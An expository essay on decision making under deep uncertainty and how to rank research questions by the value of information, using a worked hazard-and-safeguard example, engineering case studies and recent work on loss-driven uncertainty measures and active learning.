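# Robust Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Choice of Risk Research

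## Deep uncertainty and the choice of what to study

Decision making under deep uncertainty is a branch of decision analysis for choices that people must make before experts agree on the consequences. Climate policy is the usual example, and others include water supply, long-lived infrastructure and the regulation of new technologies. In each of these fields, someone must act on incomplete knowledge, and someone, often in a different office with a different budget, must decide which open question researchers should study first. An answer helps a decision maker only if it could lead to a better action, so deciding what is worth studying requires specifying which decision the study would serve.

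The standard definition comes from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, speak of deep uncertainty where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following:

1. the right conceptual model of how the main forces in a system act on each other;
2. the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in that model;
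3. the value of the outcomes that different choices might bring.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, the institute's current page on the subject, keeps all three parts.

A roulette player faces ordinary risk. She does not know where the ball will land, but everyone at the table accepts the same odds and payouts, so she can calculate her expected payout. Her uncertainty may be very large, but it is not deep. The economist Frank Knight made a similar distinction in 1921, reserving the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can calculate.

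The debate over *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome, was a disagreement about a model. The study's computer model, World3, tended to produce futures in which economic growth exhausts natural resources and then collapses. Economists objected that World3 left out prices, and that rising prices would push people to use scarce resources better or replace them. Other critics thought the model too pessimistic about technology and human foresight. Lempert and colleagues explain that modellers normally settle such disputes by repeatedly comparing predictions with data, which nobody can do for predictions about the next hundred years.

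Disagreement about probabilities is easier to resolve for some questions than for others. Lempert and colleagues thought that science might lead reasonable people to agree on one probability distribution for a physical quantity such as the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases, but they saw no such prospect for the chance that new technology will make cutting emissions much cheaper. They also pointed out that the parties to a dispute have a motive to pick whichever probabilities favour the policy they already want.

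### The basic vocabulary and the hazard example

An *action* is one of the options open to the decision maker. A *state* is one full way the world might be, in the respects that matter to the decision. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes the table that underlies formal decision theory. It has a row for each action, a column for each state, and in each cell the consequence of that action in that state. A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a consequence is. Many engineers and economists use net benefits or utilities instead, which here are losses with the sign reversed.

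A *prior* is the set of probabilities that the decision maker gives to the states before the research in question. The *expected loss* of an action is its average loss, weighted by those probabilities:

$$\text{expected loss of } a = \sum_s P(s)\,L(a,s)$$

where $P(s)$ is the prior probability of state $s$ and $L(a,s)$ is the loss from action $a$ in that state. Under ordinary risk, the classical rule is to take the action with the smallest expected loss.

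In an invented example, an activity carries a hazard with probability $p$, and a safeguard works with probability $q$, independently of whether the hazard is real. There are three possible actions. Carrying on leads to a loss of 100 if the hazard is real and no loss otherwise. Installing the safeguard leads to a loss of 25, plus another 100 if the hazard is real and the safeguard fails. Restricting the activity removes the hazard but leads to a loss of 40. The starting beliefs are $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.6$.

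| Action | Hazard real, safeguard works (0.30) | Hazard real, safeguard fails (0.20) | No hazard, safeguard works (0.30) | No hazard, safeguard fails (0.20) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Install | 25 | 125 | 25 | 25 | 45 |
| Restrict | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

For any $p$ and $q$ the three expected losses are $100p$, $25 + 100p(1-q)$ and $40$. At the starting beliefs, restricting is best.

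Although restricting is the best choice, it has the smallest loss in only one of the four columns, the one where the hazard is real and the safeguard fails. That column has a probability of 0.2, so four times out of five another action would have led to a smaller loss. The decision maker restricts because she cannot tell in advance which column she is in, and research could help her find out. One candidate project would test whether the hazard is real, and the other would test whether the safeguard works. Either could change her decision. If the hazard turned out not to exist, she would carry on and lose nothing, and if the safeguard turned out to work, she would install it and lose 25 instead of 40.

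So far this is ordinary risk, because there is one figure for $p$ and one for $q$. A single disagreement can make it deep. Suppose a second expert puts $p$ at 0.2. This expert would carry on, because the expected loss is then 20, against 33 for installing and 40 for restricting. Or suppose everyone accepts $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.6$, but one engineer rejects the assumption of independence. She thinks the safeguard works 80% of the time when the hazard is real and 40% of the time when it is not. The overall figure for $q$ is still 0.6, but the expected loss of installing falls to 35, which makes it the best action. The people who would have to live with the restriction may also put its loss at 50 instead of 40. Installing then has the lowest expected loss, at 45, even though nobody disputes any fact about the hazard or the safeguard.

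When the evidence is not enough to show which expert is right, analysts can work with a *set of priors*, also called a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that is defensible given the evidence. Each action then has a range of expected losses. If the set contains only the two experts' priors, carrying on has an expected loss of 20 under one and 50 under the other, while restricting has an expected loss of 40 under both, so minimizing expected loss no longer picks out one action. The set can also include the engineer's view of the safeguard, which is a different distribution over the same four states, but it can't represent the disagreement about how much loss a restriction causes, because that disagreement is about the losses rather than their probabilities.

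### Why the most uncertain question may not be the one to study

Sending researchers to wherever ignorance is greatest can waste money, as Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) show with a worked example in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*. A buyer must choose between three protection systems, which cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million and have increasing capacity to withstand a load. The quantity that determines how expensive a failure would be is the least well known relative to its mean, with a standard deviation of a third of the mean. The capacity of the cheapest system is known much better, with a standard deviation of a tenth of its mean.

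Straub and colleagues then calculate the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) for each assumption, which is the expected loss the buyer would avoid by settling that assumption before acting. The EVPPI is highest for the capacity of the cheapest system, at €459,000, even though the buyer would choose the middle system on current knowledge. Learning that capacity would change the choice more than a third of the time. The EVPPI for the cost of failure is only about €2,000, because learning it would change the choice about one time in a hundred.

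Knowing the maximum load that will actually strike the system would be worth €1.88 million, far more than knowing either of the other quantities. But the load is largely a matter of chance, and no study can reveal it in advance, so a question that matters a great deal to a decision can still be no use as a research project. Straub and colleagues call uncertainty due to chance aleatory and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and which research can reduce.

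Their real cases support the same conclusion. Switzerland had three candidate sites for a nuclear waste repository, and one criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. That probability depends strongly on how fast the rock is rising, so a geologist who wanted a better estimate of it would study uplift. But faster uplift raises the probability at all three sites, and Nördlich Lägern has the lowest probability whatever the uplift rate, so knowing the rate has no value for choosing between the sites. The same was true of every other uncertain input in the model. This finding covers only one of 13 criteria, and it holds only if the model is roughly right, which the parties to a deeply uncertain decision may dispute.

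The same authors examined a hypothetical yes-or-no decision on a flood basin on the Bavarian Danube, using an intermediate version of a model still under development. With future benefits discounted at 2% a year, building the basin had an expected net benefit of €6.8 million, and resolving the uncertainty about the size of indirect flood damage was worth €215,000. At a discount rate of 1%, the expected net benefit rose to €27.7 million and the value of resolving any of the uncertain inputs fell to almost zero, although the physical uncertainties were the same. How much weight to give future benefits is partly a value judgement, so people who accept the same science can disagree about which research to fund.

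The same is true in the hazard example. If restricting cost 20 instead of 40, no finding about the safeguard could make it worth installing, because installing costs 25 even if the safeguard never fails. This would hold even with $q$ at 0.5, where a yes-or-no question is most uncertain.

### Two traditions

Helgeson found in 2018 that the two groups of researchers who have worked on these problems did so largely apart, in different journals and with different notation. The older group belongs to statistical decision theory, which measures the value of information. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces this work back at least to David Blackwell, who compared experiments by how far they reduce expected loss. Dennis Lindley measured the informativeness of an experiment by Shannon's mutual information, roughly the amount that one variable reveals about another. Morris DeGroot then generalised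 that measure to arbitrary loss functions. Lindley's measure does not account for what the decision maker stands to lose, so in the variant where restricting incurs a loss of 20, with $q$ at 0.5 and $p$ at 0.6, it would rank a conclusive study of the useless safeguard question first.

From the 1960s, decision analysts such as Howard Raiffa turned this theory into a practical method: list the actions, predict the consequences of each, weight them by their likelihood and choose the action with the best average outcome. Lempert and colleagues call this "predict-then-act". They accept that it is the only logically consistent basis for a decision where its assumptions hold, but they deny that those assumptions hold over the long term. Nobody knows the likelihood of a radical invention or a political revolution, and asking experts does not help much, since they consistently underestimate how often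 they will be surprised. An action that is optimal under one guess about the future may do badly under another.

Many statisticians are not persuaded by this. Straub and colleagues see no reason why probabilities cannot represent missing knowledge, either as degrees of belief or as a pragmatic choice. That is a fair reply for a single decision maker, who can always write down what she believes, but it is weaker when several parties must agree, because one party's degrees of belief give the others no reason to adopt them. Some of the theory now allows for such differences in belief. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) defines the value of an experiment for a decision maker who holds a set of priors, and this definition reduces to the usual Bayesian value when the set contains only one prior.

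The second tradition, which developed in policy analysis, stress-tests plans. Lempert and colleagues proposed running candidate strategies through hundreds to millions of simulated futures and looking for one that does reasonably well in most of them compared with the alternatives. RAND's version, Robust Decision Making (RDM), uses these simulations to find and repair a plan's weaknesses. Helgeson argues that the main difference from decision theory is in setting up the problem, since theorists usually start from a finished table of actions and states, while applied analysts put much of their effort into building the table. He also objects, on the theorists' behalf, that applied methods often have no discernible rule for choosing the best action.

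The two traditions also differ in what they expect of science. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) wants people to manage uncertainty through their choice of action rather than count on researchers to remove all of it. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), he argues that analysis built on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. This is an advocate's judgement, since he is a founder of the rival method, but it does not dismiss research. A stress test also produces research questions. In the hazard example, an analyst would look for the beliefs under which installing the safeguard does worse than restricting. It does worse whenever the probability that the hazard is real and the safeguard fails exceeds 0.15. The starting beliefs put that probability at 0.20, and an analyst could ask whether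 it is above or below 0.15 without first getting anyone to agree on $p$ or $q$.

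## How beliefs and losses decide which uncertainties matter

The decision maker in the hazard example is about equally unsure whether the hazard is real and whether the safeguard works. To choose which to test first, she needs to know how much of her expected loss comes from each uncertainty, which she can calculate from her beliefs and the table of losses.

### Uncertainty as an expected loss

Statisticians often start from a ready-made measure of uncertainty, such as variance or Shannon entropy, which is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely. DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, started from the use to which the experimenter will put the knowledge. If someone can list the available actions and their losses, he suggested, the losses should determine the measure. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking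 Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, apply this idea to machine learning. Their measure is the expected loss of the best action under present beliefs:

$$U(P) = \min_a \sum_s P(s)\,L(a,s)$$

Xu (2020), in *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning*, calls this quantity generalised entropy. In the hazard example, it equals 40 under the starting beliefs, which is the expected loss of restricting.

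Variance and Shannon entropy are both special cases, a result that Bickford Smith and colleagues credit to the statistician Philip Dawid. For variance, suppose the action is to state a number $a$ as an estimate of an unknown quantity $z$ with mean $m$, and the loss is the squared error. Then

$$E[(a-z)^2] = (a-m)^2 + E[(z-m)^2]$$

because the cross term averages to zero. The best estimate is $a = m$, and the expected loss that remains is the variance of $z$.

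For entropy, suppose the action is to announce a probability $a(z)$ for every possible value of $z$, and the loss is $-\log a(z)$ for the value that occurs. This loss is large when the forecaster gave a low probability to what happened. The expected loss under beliefs $P$ is

$$-\sum_z P(z)\log a(z) = -\sum_z P(z)\log P(z) + \sum_z P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{a(z)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of $P$, which does not depend on the announcement. The second term is never negative, because $\ln x \le x - 1$ implies $\sum P \ln(a/P) \le \sum (a - P) \le 0$. It is zero when $a = P$, so the forecaster minimizes her expected loss by announcing her real beliefs, and that loss is then the entropy of $P$.

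Other losses lead to other measures of uncertainty. In one of Xu's examples, the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, so the measure is the probability that the best guess is wrong. Two people with the same beliefs can therefore face different amounts of uncertainty if they have different decisions to make. Entropy suits a forecaster who is scored logarithmically or an engineer who wants to keep coded messages short on average, but the decision maker in the hazard example has neither of these problems.

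### Subtracting the loss that knowledge cannot remove

Not all of the 40 is due to ignorance. If she knew everything, she would install the safeguard when the hazard was real and the safeguard worked, losing 25. She would restrict when the hazard was real and the safeguard failed, losing 40, and she would carry on without loss when there was no hazard. Her expected loss would be $0.30 \times 25 + 0.20 \times 40 = 15.5$. The remaining 24.5 is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

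$$\text{EVPI} = \min_a \sum_s P(s)\,L(a,s) - \sum_s P(s)\,\min_a L(a,s)$$

*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) calls the same difference the cost of uncertainty. It is the most that any research on the two questions could be worth to her, in the units of the loss table. For squared error and the logarithmic score, the subtraction changes nothing because a person who knows the answer has no loss.

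The subtraction does not affect the comparison between research projects either. The second term of the formula is a plain average over the states, and research does not change the probabilities on average, so its expected value stays the same. The subtraction does matter for the total. If she knew that the hazard was real and the safeguard useless, $U$ would still be 40, even though she would have nothing left to learn.

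The EVPI is zero when one state is certain, and it is a concave function of the probabilities. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* gives the standard reason for the concavity. The expected loss of any one action is linear in the probabilities, and the minimum of several linear functions is concave and remains so after subtracting another linear function. Concavity implies that research cannot increase uncertainty on average, as long as the decision maker updates her beliefs correctly.

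A single finding can still increase the EVPI, as DeGroot later pointed out in *Changes in Utility as Information*. If $p$ is only 0.1, the decision maker carries on and her EVPI is 6.9. If she then learns that the hazard is real, her EVPI rises to 9, because it now matters a great deal whether the safeguard works.

Frankel and Kamenica also state the converse, which they describe as essentially a restatement of a known result: any concave function that is zero at certainty is the cost of uncertainty for some decision. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, proves it by constructing the decision. To illustrate the method with two states, take the function $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a hazard. The tangent to its curve at a belief $r$ has height $r^2$ at $p = 0$ and $(1-r)^2$ at $p = 1$. For each $r$, let the action "announce $r$" have a loss of $r^2$ if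 there is no hazard and $(1-r)^2$ if there is one, which is the squared error of $r$ as a forecast. The expected loss of this action at any belief $p$ is the height of the tangent at $p$. Since the curve is concave, every tangent lies on or above it, and the lowest at $p$ is the one that touches the curve there. The best action is therefore to announce $p$, with an expected loss of exactly $p(1-p)$.

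Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine (2023), in *On Concave Functions over Lotteries*, found a gap in the exact statement. They constructed a concave function over three outcomes for which, at a certain belief that rules out one outcome, no best action exists, only actions that come closer and closer to the required value. The converse holds if the limit of such actions counts as a best action, and the gap does not affect decisions with finitely many options.

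The converse means that entropy is a legitimate measure of uncertainty for some decisions, so anyone who ranks research by entropy should check that their decision is one of them. The hazard decision is not, because its losses are finite (the largest is 125). Frankel and Kamenica point out that no decision with finite payoffs has entropy as its cost of uncertainty, because entropy rises infinitely steeply as beliefs move away from certainty.

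### The value of settling one question

The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) applies the same reasoning to a single unknown $X$, such as whether the hazard is real:

$$\text{EVPPI}(X) = \min_a E[L(a,s)] - \sum_x P(x)\,\min_a E[L(a,s) \mid X = x]$$

In Xu's terms, this is the generalised entropy minus the generalised conditional entropy. The generalised conditional entropy is the expected loss that remains when the decision maker can choose her action after seeing $X$.

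Suppose she settles the hazard question first. If the hazard is real, installing has an expected loss of 65 and carrying on has a loss of 100, so she restricts and loses 40. If there is no hazard, she carries on and loses nothing. Each answer has a probability of 0.5, so her expected loss falls from 40 to 20, and answering the question is worth 20.

Suppose instead that she learns whether the safeguard works. If it works, she installs it and loses 25. If it fails, she restricts and loses 40, because the expected loss is 75 from installing and 50 from carrying on. Her expected loss falls from 40 to $0.6 \times 25 + 0.4 \times 40 = 31$, so learning the answer is worth 9.

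The two questions have nearly equal entropy, 1.00 bit for the hazard and 0.97 bits for the safeguard, but knowing about the hazard is worth more than twice as much as knowing about the safeguard.

A quicker way to get these figures is to take each answer that would change her action and multiply the loss it would save by the probability of that answer. News that there is no hazard saves 40 with probability 0.5, and news that the safeguard works saves 15 with probability 0.6. Frankel and Kamenica prove that the two methods always agree if the saving is calculated using her new beliefs.

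Together the two questions are worth 24.5, which is less than the 29 their separate values add up to. Once she has settled the hazard question, the safeguard question is worth only 4.5, because she will not need a safeguard if there is no hazard. If she settles the safeguard question first, the hazard question is then worth 15.5. Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, find the same dependence on order for every measure of information derived from expected loss.

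Two questions can also be worth more together than separately. In an example from Gottwald and Braun, someone tosses two fair coins, and an observer wants to know whether they show different faces. Seeing one coin doesn't help, but seeing both gives the answer. A list of questions valued separately would therefore give each coin a value of zero.

### Reversing the order

Suppose new evidence raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 and nothing else changes. Restricting is still the best action, with a loss of 40. Learning that there is no hazard would still reduce the loss by 40, but the probability of learning this is now only 0.1, so the hazard question is worth 4. The safeguard question is still worth 9, because the loss is 25 with a working safeguard and 40 with a restriction however likely the hazard is, so it now ranks first. The order changes at $p = 0.775$, where both questions are worth 9.

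Entropy happens to give the right order here, since the entropy of the hazard question drops to 0.47 bits. But it would also be 0.47 bits at $p = 0.1$, where the hazard question is worth 6 and the safeguard question is worth nothing. The safeguard question is worthless there because the decision maker carries on with an expected loss of 10, and she wouldn't pay 25 even for a safeguard that was certain to work.

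With $p$ back at 0.5, the only change from the start is that installing the safeguard costs 2 instead of 25. Installing is now the best action, with an expected loss of 22. If she learns that the hazard is real, she switches to restricting, which has a loss of 40, compared with an expected loss of 42 for installing. If she learns that there is no hazard, she carries on without the safeguard and saves its cost of 2. Either answer saves 2, so the hazard question is worth 2. Learning that the safeguard works would not change her plan. Learning that it fails, which has a probability of 0.4, would lead her to restrict at a loss of 40 instead of installing at an expected loss of 52, so the safeguard question is worth 4.8. The order of the two questions has reversed again, although her beliefs about both are the same as at the start.

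| Case | Entropy, hazard / safeguard (bits) | Best action now | EVPI | Hazard question | Safeguard question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.00 / 0.97 | Restrict | 24.5 | 20 | 9 |
| $p = 0.9$ | 0.47 / 0.97 | Restrict | 12.1 | 4 | 9 |
| $p = 0.1$ | 0.47 / 0.97 | Carry on | 6.9 | 6 | 0 |
| Safeguard costs 2 | 1.00 / 0.97 | Install | 13.4 | 2 | 4.8 |

With the cheap safeguard, the separate values of learning whether the hazard is real and whether the safeguard works add up to 6.8, but learning both is worth 13.4. Knowing that the hazard is real makes it much more useful to know whether the safeguard works, so a funder who valued each question separately would undervalue a programme that studied both.

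The lower cost reduced the value of each question, but it did not make all information less valuable. If the decision maker already knows that the hazard is real, the safeguard question is worth 9 when the safeguard costs 25 and 22.8 when it costs 2. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) finds that whether a change to a decision problem makes information more valuable depends on how the best expected payoff varies with beliefs. Each row of the table uses a single prior, which isn't enough to tell.

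All of these figures depend on the decision maker's beliefs, which may be wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that the best action is best only according to those beliefs. Someone who is mistakenly certain that there is no hazard has an EVPI of zero and would see no reason to pay for a test. Small errors do less damage. Xu shows that when losses are bounded, $U$ can change by no more than the spread of the losses multiplied by a standard distance between the two sets of probabilities. In the starting case, a shift of 0.05 in $p$ can change $U$ by at most 5. The ranking can still flip if $p$ is close to 0.775, but there the two questions are worth nearly the same.

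### The region where the present action stays best

In each of these cases, an answer had value only if it would change the action. De Lara and Gossner (2019) turn this into a theorem in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*. They define a confidence set as all the beliefs under which every action that is best now would still be best. Information has value if and only if there is some chance, however small, that it will move the decision maker's beliefs out of this set. If no finding could do that, she could ignore the research and do just as well.

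Their example has two states and four options, which pay 3 and 0, 2 and 2, 0 and 2.5, and 0 and 0 in the first and second state respectively. The safe option, which pays 2 in either state, is best whenever the probability of the second state is between 1/3 and 4/5. If that probability is now 1/2, a report that could only move it to 0.35 or 0.75 would be worthless, because the safe option would still be best despite the large change of opinion.

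In the hazard example, restricting remains best as long as the probability of the hazard is at least 0.4 and the probability that the hazard is real and the safeguard fails is at least 0.15. With $q$ fixed at 0.6, research on the hazard has value only if it could bring $p$ below 0.4. Raising $p$, even to certainty, would not change what she does. With $p$ fixed at 0.5, research on the safeguard has value only if it could raise $q$ above 0.7.

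De Lara and Gossner also prove that the value of information is at most a constant times the average distance by which beliefs end up outside the region. For hazard research at $q = 0.6$, the value equals this bound, which is 100 times the average shortfall of $p$ below 0.4. A conclusive test brings $p$ to zero half the time, so the average shortfall is 0.2 and the value is 20, as found earlier. The same rule applies to imperfect studies, which usually move $p$ less.

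Information is most valuable at the edge of the region, where two actions have the same expected loss and a small piece of evidence can change which is better. At $p = 0.4$, carrying on and restricting both have an expected loss of 40, and answering the hazard question is worth 24. Answering it is worth 20 at $p = 0.5$, where its entropy is highest.

This is also why the size of a change in belief is a poor guide to its value. Frankel and Kamenica give the example of a choice that depends on whether a probability is above 0.5. Moving from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth a lot because it leads to a better action, while moving from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing. They prove that no mathematical distance between the old and new beliefs can equal the value of information in any decision.

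### Uncertainty from chance and from missing knowledge

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers now use the terms "aleatoric uncertainty" and "epistemic uncertainty" for too many different things.

Machine-learning researchers commonly split the entropy of a model's prediction into two parts. The "epistemic" part is the expected drop in entropy from learning the model's parameters, and the "aleatoric" part is the rest. But researchers also use "aleatoric" for the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data and the uncertainty left after unlimited further data. These quantities can differ greatly, because a model's predictions need not match the process that produces the data.

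Bickford Smith and colleagues propose first specifying the loss, how the model learns and how someone will collect new data. The reducible uncertainty is then the expected fall in $U$ after unlimited data of that kind, and the rest is irreducible. On this view, whether an uncertainty is reducible depends partly on which data anyone plans to collect. Since nobody has unlimited data, they recommend estimating the expected fall in $U$ after collecting the data people can actually get.

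They also tested how well the usual "epistemic" score predicts the long-run fall in a model's entropy. In models simple enough to solve exactly, trained on 1 to 1,000 data points, the score could be far off when data were scarce. It was a better guide to how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters. This may explain a puzzling result from their experiments on active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples to label next. Choosing by this score led to better predictions than choosing by total entropy, even though total entropy tended to estimate the long-run fall more accurately. They do not claim that this holds in general.

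The critique is aimed at machine learning, and the distinction still works for Straub and colleagues' protection system if it refers to the studies available before the buyer has to act. But calling an uncertainty reducible does not establish how much reducing it would help the decision. The Swiss uplift rate was an epistemic uncertainty, yet knowing it had no value for choosing the site.

### When the losses are unknown

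This approach needs a table of losses, and in many real decisions nobody can fill one in. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) offer little help with this in their classic textbook, *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, because they take the decision maker's numerical preferences and probabilities as given and look for the course of action consistent with both.

However, ranking research questions often doesn't require a full table. In the hazard example with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.6$, the hazard question is worth more when the safeguard costs between about 6.7 and 40, and the safeguard question is worth more when the cost is lower. A decision maker who knows only that the cost is between 10 and 30 can therefore tell that the hazard question should be studied first.

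If the plausible range includes the point where the order changes, she can treat the loss itself as uncertain. Bickford Smith and colleagues mention this option, which they call a random loss. If she thinks the safeguard is equally likely to cost 2 or 25, and she won't find out which before she acts, she should use the average cost of 13.5. Installing is then best, with an expected loss of 33.5, and the hazard question is worth 13.5, compared with 9.4 for the safeguard question. Finding out the cost would be worth only 2.5. They also mention an intrinsic loss, which scores an answer by how close its predictions are to the right ones. She then doesn't need to know the consequences, but the score leaves out the decision that the research was meant to serve.

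Frankel and Kamenica offer a way to average over many decisions. Suppose an analyst knows that someone will choose between two actions depending on whether $p$ is above some cutoff, but does not know the cutoff. If every cutoff between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average loss from uncertainty is proportional to $p(1-p)$, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. To get entropy instead, the analyst must weight each cutoff $r$ by $1/(r(1-r))$. These weights grow without limit near 0 and 1, and their total is infinite, so they cannot be probabilities. Variance therefore seems easier to defend than entropy when the analyst has no idea of the cutoff, at least for a choice this simple.

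Some comparisons don't require a loss table. As Gottwald and Braun explain, David Blackwell's ordering counts one experiment as more informative than another if it leads to a lower expected loss under every possible loss function. Studying both the hazard and the safeguard is at least as good as studying either one, whatever the losses are. But the ordering is partial, and it cannot rank the two questions against each other, because changing one loss reversed their order in the cheap safeguard example.

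Disagreements about values are the hardest case, because no study can settle how bad a restriction is for the people who have to live with it. Averaging their views would require weights, and they may not agree on those either. They may still agree about research. If the loss from restricting is 50 instead of 40, installing becomes the best action, but the hazard question is still worth 20 and the safeguard question is worth 10. Someone who puts the loss at 40 and someone who puts it at 50 would therefore act differently today, but both would test the hazard first.

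## What a study is worth before it is done

In the hazard example so far, research has answered each question with certainty. Real tests make mistakes, and someone has to decide whether to pay for a test before seeing its result. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected loss that a particular, imperfect study would avoid:

$$\text{EVSI} = \min_a E[L(a,s)] - \sum_y P(y)\,\min_a E[L(a,s) \mid y]$$

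where $y$ is a possible result of the study and $P(y)$ is its probability before anyone does the study. The formula differs from the one for the EVPPI only in that the decision maker sees a result instead of the true answer.

Suppose a hazard test is right 80% of the time, whether or not the hazard is real. At the starting beliefs of $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.6$, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Simulate the results. The test is positive with probability $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$, and otherwise negative.
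2. Update the beliefs. By Bayes' rule, $p$ rises to 0.8 after a positive result and falls to 0.2 after a negative one.
3. Choose again. At 0.8, restricting is still best, with a loss of 40. At 0.2, carrying on is best, with an expected loss of 20.
4. Average over the results: $0.5 \times 40 + 0.5 \times 20 = 30$.
5. Subtract this from the expected loss without the test: $40 - 30 = 10$.

A perfect answer was worth 20, so being wrong one time in five halves the test's value. An equally accurate safeguard test is worth 4.4. It has a 0.56 chance of a positive result, which would raise $q$ to about 0.86 and reduce the expected loss of installing to 32.1, 7.9 less than that of restricting. A negative result would not change what she does.

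These values are averages, and a worthwhile study can still turn out badly. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (Parsons and Bao, 2018) defines a study's actual value as the loss from the action taken without it minus the loss from the action taken with it. This value can be negative. With probability 0.4, the hazard test correctly finds no hazard and saves 40. With probability 0.1, it misses a real hazard, and the decision maker loses 100 instead of 40. The average is $0.4 \times 40 - 0.1 \times 60 = 10$, as before.

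### Accuracy, cost and size

A hazard test with accuracy $r$ is worth $50r - 30$ if $r$ is above 0.6, and nothing otherwise. At exactly 60%, a negative result lowers $p$ to 0.4, where carrying on and restricting have the same expected loss. A negative result from a less accurate test would leave $p$ above 0.4, so the decision maker would restrict whatever the result. The safeguard test becomes worthless when its accuracy falls to about 61%.

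To decide whether to buy a test, she also has to subtract its price from its EVSI. Health economists call the difference the expected net benefit of sampling. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (Heath, Kunst and colleagues, 2019) recommends giving priority to the study with the highest net benefit if the aim is economic efficiency. The EVSI has to cover everyone the decision affects. If ten sites face the same choice about the same hazard, a single test that informs all of them is worth 100, while its price stays the same.

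The same calculation can determine how large a study should be. If the 80% hazard test can be repeated with independent errors, one test is worth 10, two are worth 11.6 and three are worth 14.8. The value keeps rising towards 20, the value of a perfect answer. Straub and colleagues find the same pattern when they add measurements of the load on their protection system. If each test costs 2 and she must order them all in advance, the best number is three, with a net value of 8.8. If she considered the tests one at a time, she would wrongly stop at one, because the second adds only 1.6, less than its cost. With two tests, a positive and a negative result cancel out, and a third test breaks the tie.

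Independent errors are a strong assumption. If a faulty instrument causes the first error, repeating the test on the same instrument may add nothing. Studies of people can also have missing data. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data* (Benetti, Baio and Heath, 2026) finds that missing data reduce the EVSI and calculates how many more participants a study needs to make up for this. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies* (Benetti, 2026) does the same for studies without random assignment, where an outside factor may affect both the treatment people receive and how they fare.

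### Information gain and avoided loss

Researchers who automate the choice of experiments usually rank them by expected information gain, which is the average fall in entropy. This rule needs no table of losses, but it can pick the wrong study. It ranks the 80% safeguard test, which gains 0.27 bits and is worth 4.4, above a 70% hazard test that gains 0.12 bits and is worth 5. The 60% hazard test reduces entropy by 0.03 bits on average but is worth nothing.

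Information gain also doesn't measure how much harm different errors cause. Suppose one hazard test never misses a real hazard but gives a false alarm 40% of the time when there is no hazard, while another never gives a false alarm but misses 40% of real hazards. Both are right 80% of the time and gain 0.40 bits. The first is worth 12 and the second 8, because a false alarm adds 40 to the loss by causing an unnecessary restriction, while a miss adds 60 by raising the loss from 40 to 100.

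One possible remedy is to measure information about the decision instead of the world. *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making* (Filstroff, Sundin and colleagues, 2021) considers a doctor who must choose a treatment for one patient and can pay for more data on others. Data chosen for ordinary information gain may barely affect the predictions for this patient, or may improve the predictions for a treatment that is very unlikely to be the best. The paper's method instead selects the data expected to reveal most about which treatment is best, and it led to more accurate decisions in experiments on simulated and real data.

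But knowing which decision is best is worth more in some cases than in others. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that ranking options by how much information they give about the best decision can pick one worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the best available option. In a version of its example, someone must guess two independent yes-or-no facts. The first is a fair coin toss, and a wrong guess costs 0.002. The second is true with probability 0.1, and a wrong guess costs 1. Learning the first gains 1 bit and saves 0.001 on average, while learning the second gains 0.47 bits and saves 0.1, a hundred times as much.

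Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, therefore choose data by expected loss. For each candidate observation, they estimate the expected loss of the best action after seeing it, averaged over the possible results. The EVSI formula subtracts this same quantity. For the logarithmic score, this method gives the same choices as information gain. For other losses, it requires finding the best action separately for every possible result, which is usually too slow. They prove that this step has an exact formula for a broad family of losses, the weighted Bregman divergences, which includes squared error and the logarithmic score.

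In their simplest experiment, an algorithm had to learn a curve from noisy measurements. It started with 3 measurements and chose 25 more from 65 candidate points. One version chose points to reduce the squared error, and another to reduce a weighted squared error that counted mistakes more where the curve was high. Over 25 runs, the first version had an average squared error of 0.34 and the second 1.59. Their average weighted errors were 107 and 72. Choosing points at random led to a squared error of 0.92, so by that measure random choice was better than choosing points to reduce the weighted error.

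The pattern held in their other experiments. On three real datasets, about concrete, yacht hulls and house prices, each version did best on the loss it targeted. On the house prices they also tried a loss that penalizes overestimates more than underestimates, and the methods often differed by a factor of ten. In the classification experiments, two classes in each dataset counted 50 times as much as the others, and a weighted form of information gain led to a lower weighted loss than the ordinary form.

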